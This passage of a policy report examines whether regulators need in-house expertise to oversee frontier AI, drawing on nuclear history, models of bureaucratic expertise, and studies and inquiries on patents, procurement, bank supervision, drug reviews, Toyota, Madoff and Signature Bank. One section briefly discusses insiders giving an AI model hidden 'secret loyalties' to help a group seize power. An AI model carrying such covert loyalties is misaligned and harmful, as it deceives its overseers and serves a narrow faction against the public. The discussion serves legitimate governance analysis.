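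The Manhattan Project shows that a government can acquire rare expertise quickly if it has money, urgency and leaders whom other experts trust. But most nuclear physicists in 1942 worked at universities, and many wanted to defeat Germany. Today's leading AI researchers work for companies that pay them partly in shares, and few would welcome the windowless rooms and intrusive vetting that secret work requires. Government control also did not prevent theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

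### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the nuclear programme from the Army, along with its laboratories and much of the country's nuclear expertise. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license its reactors and keep them safe. A commissioner who refused a licence would therefore slow an industry that the commission was supposed to encourage.

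The conflict soon appeared in a decision about Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be confident that it could operate there safely. The commission approved construction anyway and withheld the report. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted. No one was hurt, and the accident doesn't prove that the advisers had foreseen this fault, but the commission had overridden the people best placed to judge the risk.

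A later dispute was about emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core with water if the normal supply fails. Small-scale tests around 1970 suggested that the water might not reach the core. At the commission's hearings in 1972, researchers from its own laboratories expressed doubts about its safety rules, often under questioning from lawyers for environmental groups. The commission's specialists had the relevant knowledge, but much of it became public only because outsiders pressed for it.

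Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. The new regulator inherited staff from the old commission's regulatory division, so it started with some expertise. For AI, this history supports the claim that people gain expertise by doing the work. It also suggests that the people who build AI models should not approve them, and that a separate regulator will need to draw some of its specialists from among them.

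### Concentrated power and lost scrutiny

Even a competent state-led project could fail, because the people who controlled it might abuse it. Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good for this reason. Rival companies have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and a merger would remove them. Insiders could then more easily give a model secret loyalties, meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group, which could help them seize power.

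They accept that legislators could reduce the danger. The law could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and bar it from political lobbying. But a powerful project might ignore these rules or get them changed, whereas a company can't pass laws to get rid of its competitors. Aschenbrenner would answer that private companies could also use superintelligence to seize power, and that constitutional checks have a better record than corporate ones. But constitutional checks work only if the people who operate them know what is happening, and the Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret from the vice president and most of Congress.

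Adding countries to the project reduces the danger that one government will abuse it, but the project might then become too powerful to control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a successful global project could be powerful relative to any single member state.

An error also does more harm when there is only one project. If its staff misread a test, no competitor will have tried another method. The EU took this kind of risk in June 2026, when it gave one consortium up to 2.5% of its shared supercomputing capacity for a year to build a large open model. *Sovereign Compute*, by aicentral, notes that the plan has no fallback if the consortium fails. A state can still create some competition within its own programme. The American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to challenge Los Alamos, and the two later reviewed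 each other's designs. An AI project could similarly pay two teams to evaluate each model independently, though this would divide a small group of experts.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with scrutiny. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, but assessors of a classified project could not safely have that freedom. Belfield warns that Cold War secrecy helped sustain false alarms, including the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, because few people could challenge the evidence. He recommends open debate inside the project, protection for whistleblowers, and strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Congress would need its own technical staff with security clearances, because otherwise its members would have to ask the project's scientists whether the project was safe.

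## Does a regulator's expertise change outcomes? Models and statistical studies

People who disagree about the state's role in frontier AI are often disagreeing about matters of fact. Four questions divide them:

- Does a regulator's expertise change outcomes? Supporters of a public agency assume that specialists would make better decisions about releases. The American Enterprise Institute doubts that anyone knows enough to certify a model as safe.
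- Does expertise survive dependence on the industry? Private verifiers may know more than officials, but they need the developers' cooperation and often their money.
- Does expertise count without legal authority? CAISI and UK AISI employ specialists who cannot block a release, while some officials who can block one have no technical staff.
- Can the state obtain expertise? Advocates of state-led development think officials must help build models in order to understand them. Others think a government can hire specialists, or license people who already have the knowledge.

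The rest of this report matters little if a regulator's expertise doesn't change outcomes. Governments have reviewed too few frontier AI models for anyone to measure the effect of expertise directly, so the evidence comes from formal models of how officials behave and from statistical studies of patents, government contracts, banks and drugs.

### What a better tester is worth

An invented example shows how much could depend on a tester's skill. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. A skilled tester catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A weak tester catches 60% and wrongly flags 25%. On average, they would get these results:

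| | Skilled tester | Weak tester |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | 4.75 | 23.75 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 49% | 11% |
| Chance that a passed model is dangerous | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The weak tester flags almost 27 models, but only 3 of them are dangerous. An official who acts on these warnings will be wrong eight times out of nine, and may start to ignore them. The skilled tester flags about nine models, few enough for a second team to examine each closely.

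Some supporters of a small government role claim that a poorly informed regulator is worse than none. The same numbers help to show when this is true. Suppose that blocking one safe model causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing one dangerous model causes a loss of *M* units. Without any testing, the expected loss is 5*M*. With the weak tester it is 2*M* + 23.75, which is lower only if *M* is more than about 8, so the claim is right about this tester when the dangers are modest. With the skilled tester it is 0.5*M* + 4.75, which is lower once *M* is just above 1.

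Banning all 100 models would lose 95 units, because 95 of them are safe. Once *M* passes about 36, that is a smaller loss than relying on the weak tester would bring. The skilled tester remains better than a ban until *M* reaches about 180. Greater skill therefore widens the range of dangers for which testing is better than either releasing everything or banning everything.

### Why an official would become an expert

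Officials don't start with all the knowledge they need, and acquiring it takes effort they could spend on something else. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models the conditions under which an official would make that effort.

Their model has a legislature, an official and two periods. In each period the official chooses a policy *x*, and the outcome is *x* + *ω*, where *ω* is a shock that no one controls. The legislature wants an outcome of zero, while an official who cares about policy wants a different outcome. An official who becomes an expert, at a cost *c*, learns the shock before choosing and can correct for it. The legislature limits the official to policies between −*D* and *D*, where *D* is the official's discretion.

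In the model, officials are of two types. "Slackers" care only about pay, and because jobs outside government pay more in the second period, they never study and soon leave. "Zealots" care about policy and will accept lower pay for the chance to shape it. But much of what they learn, such as how the agency's records work, is worth little to another employer. A zealot who studies hard and then loses the job, or has to carry out someone else's policy, has wasted the effort.

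An invented example shows why an official needs both job security and some control over policy for studying to be worthwhile. Suppose studying takes a zealot 4 units of effort and brings 2 units of satisfaction from better policy in the first period. Keeping the job for a second period, with wide discretion, brings another 4 units, minus 1 for lost pay. If the chance of keeping the job is *ρ*, studying is worthwhile when 2 + 3*ρ* ≥ 4, so the official needs at least a two-in-three chance of staying. If the legislature grants so little discretion that the second period brings only 2 units before the lost pay, the condition becomes 2 + *ρ* ≥ 4, which even a guaranteed job can't meet.

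The legislature ends up with either a civil service that has no discretion, whose officials learn nothing and leave, or one in which zealots become experts and stay but move policy towards their own views. It never gets neutral experts who do exactly what it wants, because officials without opinions have no reason to study. Expertise also fails to develop if government pay is too low, learning takes too much effort, or officials' views are so far from the legislature's that it won't trust them. More surprisingly, expertise fails to develop when nearly every official is a zealot, because each can leave and rely on an equally committed successor to do the work.

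The model's conclusion follows from its assumptions, and one of them, that expertise is valuable only inside the agency, fits AI poorly. Someone who learns to test AI models can sell that skill to a developer, so the job market already rewards it. That may be one reason UK AISI could assemble specialists despite having no regulatory power for them to use. The model better fits knowledge that people acquire only inside an agency, such as which developers' past assurances proved wrong and which of the agency's own tests gave misleading results.

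Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this work to agencies' pay and promotion rules. They found that the rules that keep zealots and remove slackers differ considerably depending on whether the expertise has value in the private sector. They also assumed that political leaders cannot make a binding promise not to meddle. The same problem would arise under the American bills that let the Commerce Secretary decide whether to suspend a model, because specialists have less reason to spend years improving findings that the Secretary can ignore.

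Gailmard and Patty's result poses another problem for supporters of a public agency. If experts stay in government because of strong convictions, an AI regulator will probably attract people who especially fear catastrophe or especially want AI to spread. Giving them less discretion would limit the effect of their opinions on policy but also make the job less attractive to them.

### When most of the knowledge is inside the industry

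In Gailmard and Patty's model, an official can become an expert by studying. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, models an industry so complex that officials have almost no source of expertise except the industry itself. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn about those effects only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.

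In a working paper (2011), McCarty found that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome tends to favour the regulated firm. An agency that doesn't know what a stricter rule would do has weak grounds for imposing one. McCarty developed the idea while working on a book about the financial crisis.

The other main result is that an agency whose aims differ from the firm's can discourage the firm from investing. For example, a developer might build an expensive system for detecting misuse, and the agency, seeing that it works, might require a much stricter version. A developer that expects this response will invest less in the first place, and neither side will learn what was possible. McCarty describes this as the firm's fear that the agency will expropriate its investment. Disagreeing with the industry therefore gives a regulator more reason to demand change but may leave it with less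 to learn from.

McCarty's model shows a tendency toward capture but does not show that capture is inevitable. David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, the historian of drug regulation, edited a book on preventing capture. They conclude that the old view that powerful firms always capture their regulators is increasingly hard to reconcile with the evidence. They regard independent experts as one remedy.

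AI resembles McCarty's industry in some respects. Developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong, and disclosure rules alone don't transfer that understanding. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. It adds that officials need technical tools and an organisation able to use them, and that governments rarely have both.

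But the assumption that an agency can learn only by watching the firm does not always hold for AI. UK AISI and CAISI can run their own tests on a finished model and discover things its developer missed, which makes them less dependent on the developer's account. They still rely on the developer for the training history and for access to the model, so independent testing should reduce the bias McCarty describes without removing it.

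### Patent examiners who have less time

The most detailed of the statistical studies concerns the US Patent Office. Examiners have an average of 19 hours to decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. By law, they must grant the patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) use the fact that each promotion reduces the time a patent examiner may spend on an application by 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents, for example, has 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest.

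Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 patent examiners through more than a million decisions made up to July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so a lenient examiner could not distort the result. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better inventions.

Examiners granted patents 18.6 percentage points more often at the highest grade than at the lowest. The difference fell to 10.3 points after controlling for years of experience. Examiners with less time to review applications also contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in each patent, which suggests that they searched less. They cited obviousness less often as a reason for refusal. Obviousness takes the most time to establish because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents.

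To find out whether the additional patents were mistakes, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted in both places as well than patents they granted at the lowest grade. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as much time as those at the lowest grade, the American office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

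Grant rates rose even after the early promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, so lighter supervision alone does not seem to explain why promoted examiners grant more. Pay rises within a grade, which did not reduce examination time, did not raise grant rates. Within each grade, examiners who stayed long enough became stricter, perhaps because they learned to write better refusals, and then became more lenient again at the next promotion. The foreign offices are an imperfect benchmark, though, and the separate estimates for the lower grades depend heavily on examiners who took longer than usual to earn promotion.

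This is evidence about the effect of review time, because the promoted examiners knew at least as much as before and still made worse decisions on average. A government could similarly lose much of the benefit of hiring excellent AI specialists if it gives each of them too many models to review.

The burden of proof also affects which errors a rushed regulator makes. A rushed patent examiner grants too many patents because the office has to prove that an application should be refused. An AI regulator short of time would tend to let dangerous models through under the July FRONTIER Act and to hold safe ones back under the MONITOR Act.

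### Procurement offices and the people who leave them

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020), a study of American government contracts, comes closer to measuring competence itself. It uses the deaths of particular types of employee, because a death can reduce an office's competence but its timing should be unrelated to how difficult the office's contracts are. Simply comparing good offices with bad ones would not be enough, since an office that handles difficult projects may have late contracts and discouraged staff for reasons unrelated to its skill.

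One study combined records of individual contracts for services and construction with data on the competence of each federal bureau. Greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations. An early draft (Decarolis and Iossa 2018) estimated that if every federal bureau had been as competent as NASA, which was in the top 10%, contracts would have finished 7.2 million days sooner in total between 2010 and 2015, and price renegotiations would have fallen by $13.5 billion. The abstract of the published version omits these totals, so they are best treated as a rough indication.

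Cooperation among colleagues appeared to drive much of the effect. It was also the best predictor of performance in *Buyer Quality and Procurement Outcomes* (2016), a forerunner of the study, which used federal employees' survey answers about their own workplaces. Such surveys may partly measure morale, and a colleague's death can disrupt an office for reasons that have little to do with lost skill. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge an AI regulator by how many famous researchers it has. A biologist and a machine-learning engineer who don't work well together may miss a danger that either could have explained to the other.

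Research on Russian procurement supports the general result with a different method. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), by Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi, examined 16 million purchases and attributed 39% of the variation in the prices public bodies paid for near-identical goods to the officials and organisations doing the buying. It also found that a policy of favouring domestic suppliers improved results only where the buyers were ineffective. The best rule may therefore depend on who applies it, which is a reason to design an AI law around the staff the regulator can expect to have.

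### Bank supervisors' hours

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) addresses this with a structural model of how supervisors allocate their hours and how those hours affect a bank's risk. It estimates both relationships from the Federal Reserve's records, then calculates what would have happened under other conditions.

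"Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision: Trade-Offs and Outcomes" found that supervision had a significant effect on banks' risk, and that large banks needed fewer hours of supervision in proportion to their size. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours towards the largest banks, whose failure could damage the whole economy, and the average risk across all banks rose as a result. That may still have been a sensible trade-off.

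Eisenbach and colleagues also found that supervisors' time was especially scarce around the financial crisis. In a summary for the New York Fed's blog, Eisenbach (2016) explained that when distress required more attention, supervisors spent less time on small banks and as much as before on large ones. An AI regulator with one small team could face the same choice. If all its cyber specialists spent a month on an emergency at one developer, it would have to delay or shorten its reviews of other developers' models.

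The results of a structural model depend on its assumptions, so it helps that other methods give similar results. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, uses the fact that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive extra attention, so a bank in one district may get more than an equally big bank in another. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

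John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied an actual loss of supervisors in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and examinations fell sharply. The associations it supervised grew faster and made riskier loans, and more of them later failed. This case is the closest of these to an agency suddenly losing its experienced staff. But the office lost staff and experience at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much harm either loss would have done alone.

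### Drug reviews near a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, and compared drugs approved in those months with drugs approved at other times.

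Drugs approved just before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and about 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with a small effect or a very large one. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal that published the study.

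In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. They also found evidence that the rush may have cut short the last stage of discussion with the agency's outside advisers. However, reviewers may finish the simple cases early, in which case the drugs left until the deadline were riskier from the start.

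Even if deadlines cause some bad approvals, they may be worth having. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. Drugs that the FDA later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so these figures reflect deadlines and extra staff together. The American executive order set a 30-day period for testing AI models but provided no comparable source of income.

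### How much of this applies to AI

The studies measure different things. Patent examiners had less time, procurement offices became less competent, and bank supervisors had to divide limited hours. In each field, the regulator or buyer with more capacity generally did better, which is enough to show that a public body's ability makes some difference. It is much harder to say how large the difference would be for AI.

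One reason is that an AI regulator would make few decisions. Frakes and Wasserman could detect a change of a few percentage points because they had over a million applications. Suppose an AI regulator reviewed 20 frontier models a year and 5% were dangerous, as in the invented example above. It would see about one dangerous model a year, and the weak tester would have a 60% chance of catching it. A year without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of the tester's skill. Even after five years, the weak tester would have about an 8% chance of having caught every dangerous model, compared with 59% for the skilled one.

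The regulator would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. A government office eventually learns whether a contract ran late, and a doctor can report a drug's side effects. But if an AI regulator blocks a safe model, nobody sees how it would have behaved, and if the regulator approves a dangerous one, the harm may appear only after a user discovers how to cause it. Patent examiners who stayed in the same grade seem to have improved with practice. An AI tester gets less feedback, however, and some of what the tester learned two years ago may no longer apply.

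Better average outcomes are also weak evidence that a regulator can prevent catastrophes. A supervisor who reduces the usual risk of bank loans may still miss a rare fraud. Most of the argument for regulating frontier AI concerns events that have never happened, so no historical record can show how often expert reviewers would prevent them.

Expertise may do little to improve outcomes if experts gain from hiding what they know. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors who could measure pollution correctly still reported false readings when the plants chose and paid them. Officials who hope for a job with the companies they oversee may face a similar temptation. The patent and procurement studies cannot show how serious this problem would be in AI, where a few developers employ many of the people who understand the technology.

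CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office could each test the same model and reach their own conclusions before comparing them, much as Frakes and Wasserman compared decisions in three patent offices. A disagreement would show that at least one office had made an error, and the three teams could then look for the cause without waiting for an accident. Agreement would be less informative if all three had used the same tests. Developers would also have to give every office similar access, which Britain struggled to get in autumn 2026.

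## Regulators that lacked specialists: Toyota, Madoff and Signature Bank

Unlike averages across thousands of patents or banks, official inquiries can sometimes show how a missing specialist leads to a particular mistake, because investigators read the regulator's files and question its staff. But governments order inquiries after failures, so they rarely investigate an understaffed office that avoided disaster. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easy to pick out the warning that mattered from among many others.

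### Toyota's runaway cars

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty police officer and three of his relatives. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. But other drivers had complained for years that their Toyotas accelerated on their own, and many of these cars had an electronic throttle, in which a computer reads a sensor on the pedal and controls the engine's power. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, had to find out whether a fault in the electronics could also make a car accelerate out of control.

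In a letter to Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood, the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) wrote that, according to officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. LaHood disputed this at a hearing the next day. He first said that some of the agency's 125 engineers were electrical engineers, then said under further questioning that there were two (Niedermeyer, 2010). The Congressional Research Service's *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles* also counted two. LaHood gave reporters a different total of 230 engineers, including software engineers (CNNMoney, 2010).

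The committee's figure was therefore probably a little too low. But two electrical engineers were very few for an agency with 635 employees (according to IEEE Spectrum) at a time when a new car contained at least 30 small computers.

The committee's evidence about how NHTSA had used its staff was more damaging. The agency had received about 2,600 complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyotas since 2000, but had investigated the electronics only once, in 2004. Its data showed that the rate of complaints about speed in the Toyota Camry had risen by 400% after the electronic throttle was introduced. NHTSA opened the 2004 investigation based on 37 complaints. Less than three weeks later, the lead investigator excluded long episodes in which the brakes had allegedly failed to stop the car, which removed 27 of the 37. NHTSA staff later explained that no single fault could both open the throttle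 and disable the brakes, so these drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

Before a technical meeting, the investigator told Toyota that it could ignore parts of his suggested agenda because he was "not very knowledgeable" about the system. Toyota then demonstrated the features that were supposed to make the throttle fail safely. The committee found no sign that anyone at NHTSA consulted an electronics expert before closing the case that July. The agency had the authority to hire outside specialists but didn't use it.

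### What NASA found, and who disagreed

In March 2010 LaHood announced that NASA would help. It had engineers who understood control software and electromagnetic interference, which can disturb a circuit. They spent about ten months on the problem and examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that faulty electronics caused large unintended accelerations. The only known causes of dangerous incidents were pedals that stuck or became trapped.

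IEEE Spectrum quotes LaHood's summary: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) was more careful. It explained that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such complex software free of errors, so failing to find proof of a fault did not rule one out.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, argued that NASA and NHTSA had still not brought in independent engineers who design and test engine controls. The consultancy thought this left the agencies unable to challenge what they heard from Toyota and Exponent, the engineering firm that Toyota's lawyers had hired.

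Other specialists later had more time to examine Toyota's software for an Oklahoma lawsuit over a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software, examined the source code for the plaintiffs. He testified that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open. Several of the fail-safes were in the same part of the program, so they would stop too. Barr also said that NASA had wrongly believed the car's main memory could detect and correct such errors. Another expert, Philip Koopman, criticised the design of the whole safety system.

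In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The company settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The verdict did not establish what had happened in the car. A corrupted bit leaves no trace after the engine restarts, and the experts had demonstrated the failure by deliberately causing it. Toyota continued to deny that its software was at fault. NASA and the plaintiffs' experts agreed that nobody had proved the software safe, but they disagreed about how far a plausible fault could explain real crashes.

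If NHTSA had employed more software engineers in 2004, they could have asked for the source code and questioned Toyota's demonstration. They might have found the weakness that Barr described, or settled the public's doubts years earlier. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2012 that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigations, but found it troubling that the agency had needed NASA's help to answer questions about electronics convincingly.

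More software engineers would have helped less with the causes that everyone accepts. A floor mat can trap a pedal in any car, and an investigator can notice that without knowing anything about code. The rival explanation is that NHTSA assumed too early that drivers were at fault, then excluded complaints that might have shown otherwise. Toyota also withheld information. LaHood admitted that his investigators had trouble getting data from the cars' "black box" recorders, according to Boulder Weekly's *Top Toyota executive says company hasn't ruled out electronics problem*. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, and admitted that it had misled the public about trapped and sticking pedals.

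### Madoff's imaginary trades

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the organiser pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and to limit the risk with options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. He made none of these trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, examined or investigated his business several times without discovering the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

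David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, then investigated the SEC. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) lists six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. The SEC received the most detailed one in several versions. The 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The signs included Madoff's impossibly steady profits and his claim to trade more options than seemed realistic.

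It takes some financial knowledge to see why those claims were suspicious, but much less to check whether the trades took place, because other institutions keep records of who trades and holds American securities. Consultants to the inspector general considered this kind of independent verification the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme, and SEC staff came close to taking that step at least five times.

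| Year | Independent source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps records of securities holdings | Obtained DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2003 | National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| 2005 | Barclays, a bank that Madoff said cleared his trades in London | Heard that his account showed no recent trades, but never contacted the British affiliate that Barclays mentioned |
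| 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on a particular date, but did nothing more |
| 2006 | DTC | Got his account number from Madoff but did not check it |

Madoff later said that he thought it was "game over" when he handed over the DTC account number, and that he was astonished when nobody followed up, according to Insurance Journal (2009).

The consultants later obtained the kind of data that the 2003 letter would have requested, which the examiners had decided that year would take too long to review. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the consultants compared the trades Madoff had reported to one investment fund with the trades his whole firm had reported to NASD, for 14 stocks on a few days in March 2005. The fund's supposed trades exceeded the firm's actual total for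 every stock on every day.

### Inexperience at an agency that had specialists

Kotz described the teams as relatively inexperienced. The 2004 team investigated front-running, in which a broker trades for its own benefit just before carrying out a customer's order, because that was what its members knew. The complaint raised quite different issues. The examiners didn't understand how Madoff's firm was supposed to complete its trades and relied on his account of it. They caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations.

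The SEC examined Madoff with less expertise than it had on staff. Its specialists in investment advisers would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the assets, as the office's own managers acknowledged, but nobody asked them. Neither team had the usual middle manager during its examination. Two offices examined Madoff without knowing about each other until Madoff told one of them. Some staff feared legal liability if they contacted the funds that invested with him.

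Harry Markopolos, the financial analyst who wrote the most detailed complaint, told Congress that the SEC's staff could not understand modern financial products. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe* that he thought the SEC could have stopped the fraud in 2000, when it was under $7 billion. By the time Madoff confessed, the fraud was estimated at $50 billion, though much of that was fictitious profit. The SEC's failed examinations probably added to the losses, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. The American Enterprise Institute fears that government certificates for AI models would create the same false sense of security.

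But The Washington Times (2009) quotes Markopolos as blaming "a combination of incompetence and an unwillingness to take on a big player". Madoff was prominent and had served on SEC advisory committees. Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered or that personal ties, including an SEC official's relationship with Madoff's niece, had influenced the work. Deference is harder for an inquiry to trace than a bribe or an order, so Markopolos may still be partly right.

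Better specialists would probably have exposed Madoff if managers had put them on the case and let them finish. Even an inexperienced team could have exposed him if it had been required to check a sample of trades with an outside source. The inspector general recommended such a rule, along with 36 other changes, and the examination office accepted them all. A similar rule could help an AI regulator. If its staff had to rerun a sample of every developer's safety tests, they would depend less on noticing which developer seemed untrustworthy.

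### Signature Bank and the empty posts

Madoff's examiners were unsuited to the job, whereas the team that supervised Signature Bank was often understaffed. Signature, a New York bank, more than doubled its assets in two years, from $50.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $118.4 billion at the end of 2021. Much of the growth came from deposits above the government insurance limit, including money from cryptocurrency businesses. Uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

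The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, was also Signature's main federal supervisor. Its examiners had to judge whether the bank could meet sudden withdrawals and whether its managers were controlling the risks of growth. Signature failed on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The failure cost the insurance fund about $2.4 billion, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York*.

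An internal review by the FDIC's chief risk officer (FDIC, 2023) found that since 2020 an average of 40% of the 61 posts for supervising large banks in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The team supervising Signature had only three authorised posts in 2017 and five from 2018 to 2021. It had at least one vacancy 60% of the time, and 17 people served on it in about six years. When the lead examiner's term ended in 2021, the FDIC advertised the post twice and found no qualified applicant, so it gave the work to a supervisor who also kept his existing job.

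The office borrowed staff and usually came close to its planned hours or exceeded them, so the number of hours alone would not have revealed the problem. But newcomers needed at least six months to learn a large bank, and permanent staff had to spend time teaching them. Between 2017 and 2021 the office cancelled or postponed 14 planned reviews of particular risks, about 30% of the total, generally because of staff shortages. Two of these reviews covered the mathematical models the bank used to measure its own risks.

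The delays became worse as the bank grew. The FDIC did not send Signature its annual report on the bank for 2021 until 13 December 2022. The report still rated the board and senior managers as satisfactory, even though a review in March 2022 had found serious weaknesses in how the bank made decisions. Examiners had discussed these weaknesses with the bank's managers that May, but the bank did not receive the written findings until January 2023. Its response was due on 9 March, but it asked for more time and failed on 12 March.

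### Could a full team have saved Signature?

The 2022 review allows a rough comparison between a weaker team and a stronger one at the same bank. The office had added experienced examiners for it, and they found basic weaknesses in management. FDIC officials suspected that earlier teams had missed these weaknesses, and recalled having to rewrite those teams' reports. More specialists joined that autumn and found further problems. The officials were judging in hindsight and had a reason to blame vacancies, but their account fits what happened in Texas after 1983, when a regulator lost most of its supervisors and the associations it oversaw took more risks.

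The FDIC concluded that it should have downgraded Signature's management rating as early as the second half of 2021. A lower rating would have supported formal action against the bank more than a year before it failed. The FDIC also faulted the office's managers for decisions that were not due to vacancies. They held back the letter on the 2022 review because the previous year's report was unfinished, although they could have sent the letter first. The FDIC's inspector general also found missed opportunities to downgrade the bank, according to Regulatory Report's *Review of FDIC handling of failed Signature Bank cites missed opportunities* (2023).

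The FDIC found that the root cause of Signature's failure was poor management, and that the immediate cause was panic after two other banks collapsed. Even a full team of examiners might not have stopped the run, because Signature lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours on 10 March. Earlier pressure might have persuaded its managers to keep more cash or rely less on uninsured deposits, but they had often been slow to act on examiners' recommendations.

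### Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors saw the problem

The Federal Reserve, which published its review of Silicon Valley Bank on the same day as the FDIC's report, was also short of staff. Between 2016 and 2022 its number of supervisors fell by 3% while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%, according to Kitco's *Supervisory staff shortages come into focus in Fed, FDIC reviews* (2023). But supervisors had already identified many of the bank's weaknesses, so the review's main lesson is not about staffing.

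Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were uninsured. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted shortcomings in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022, four months before the bank failed. In late 2021 they issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals and still rated that ability satisfactory. In 2022 they downgraded its management and began to prepare a formal agreement committing the bank to improvements. They had not delivered it when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. The bank then had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

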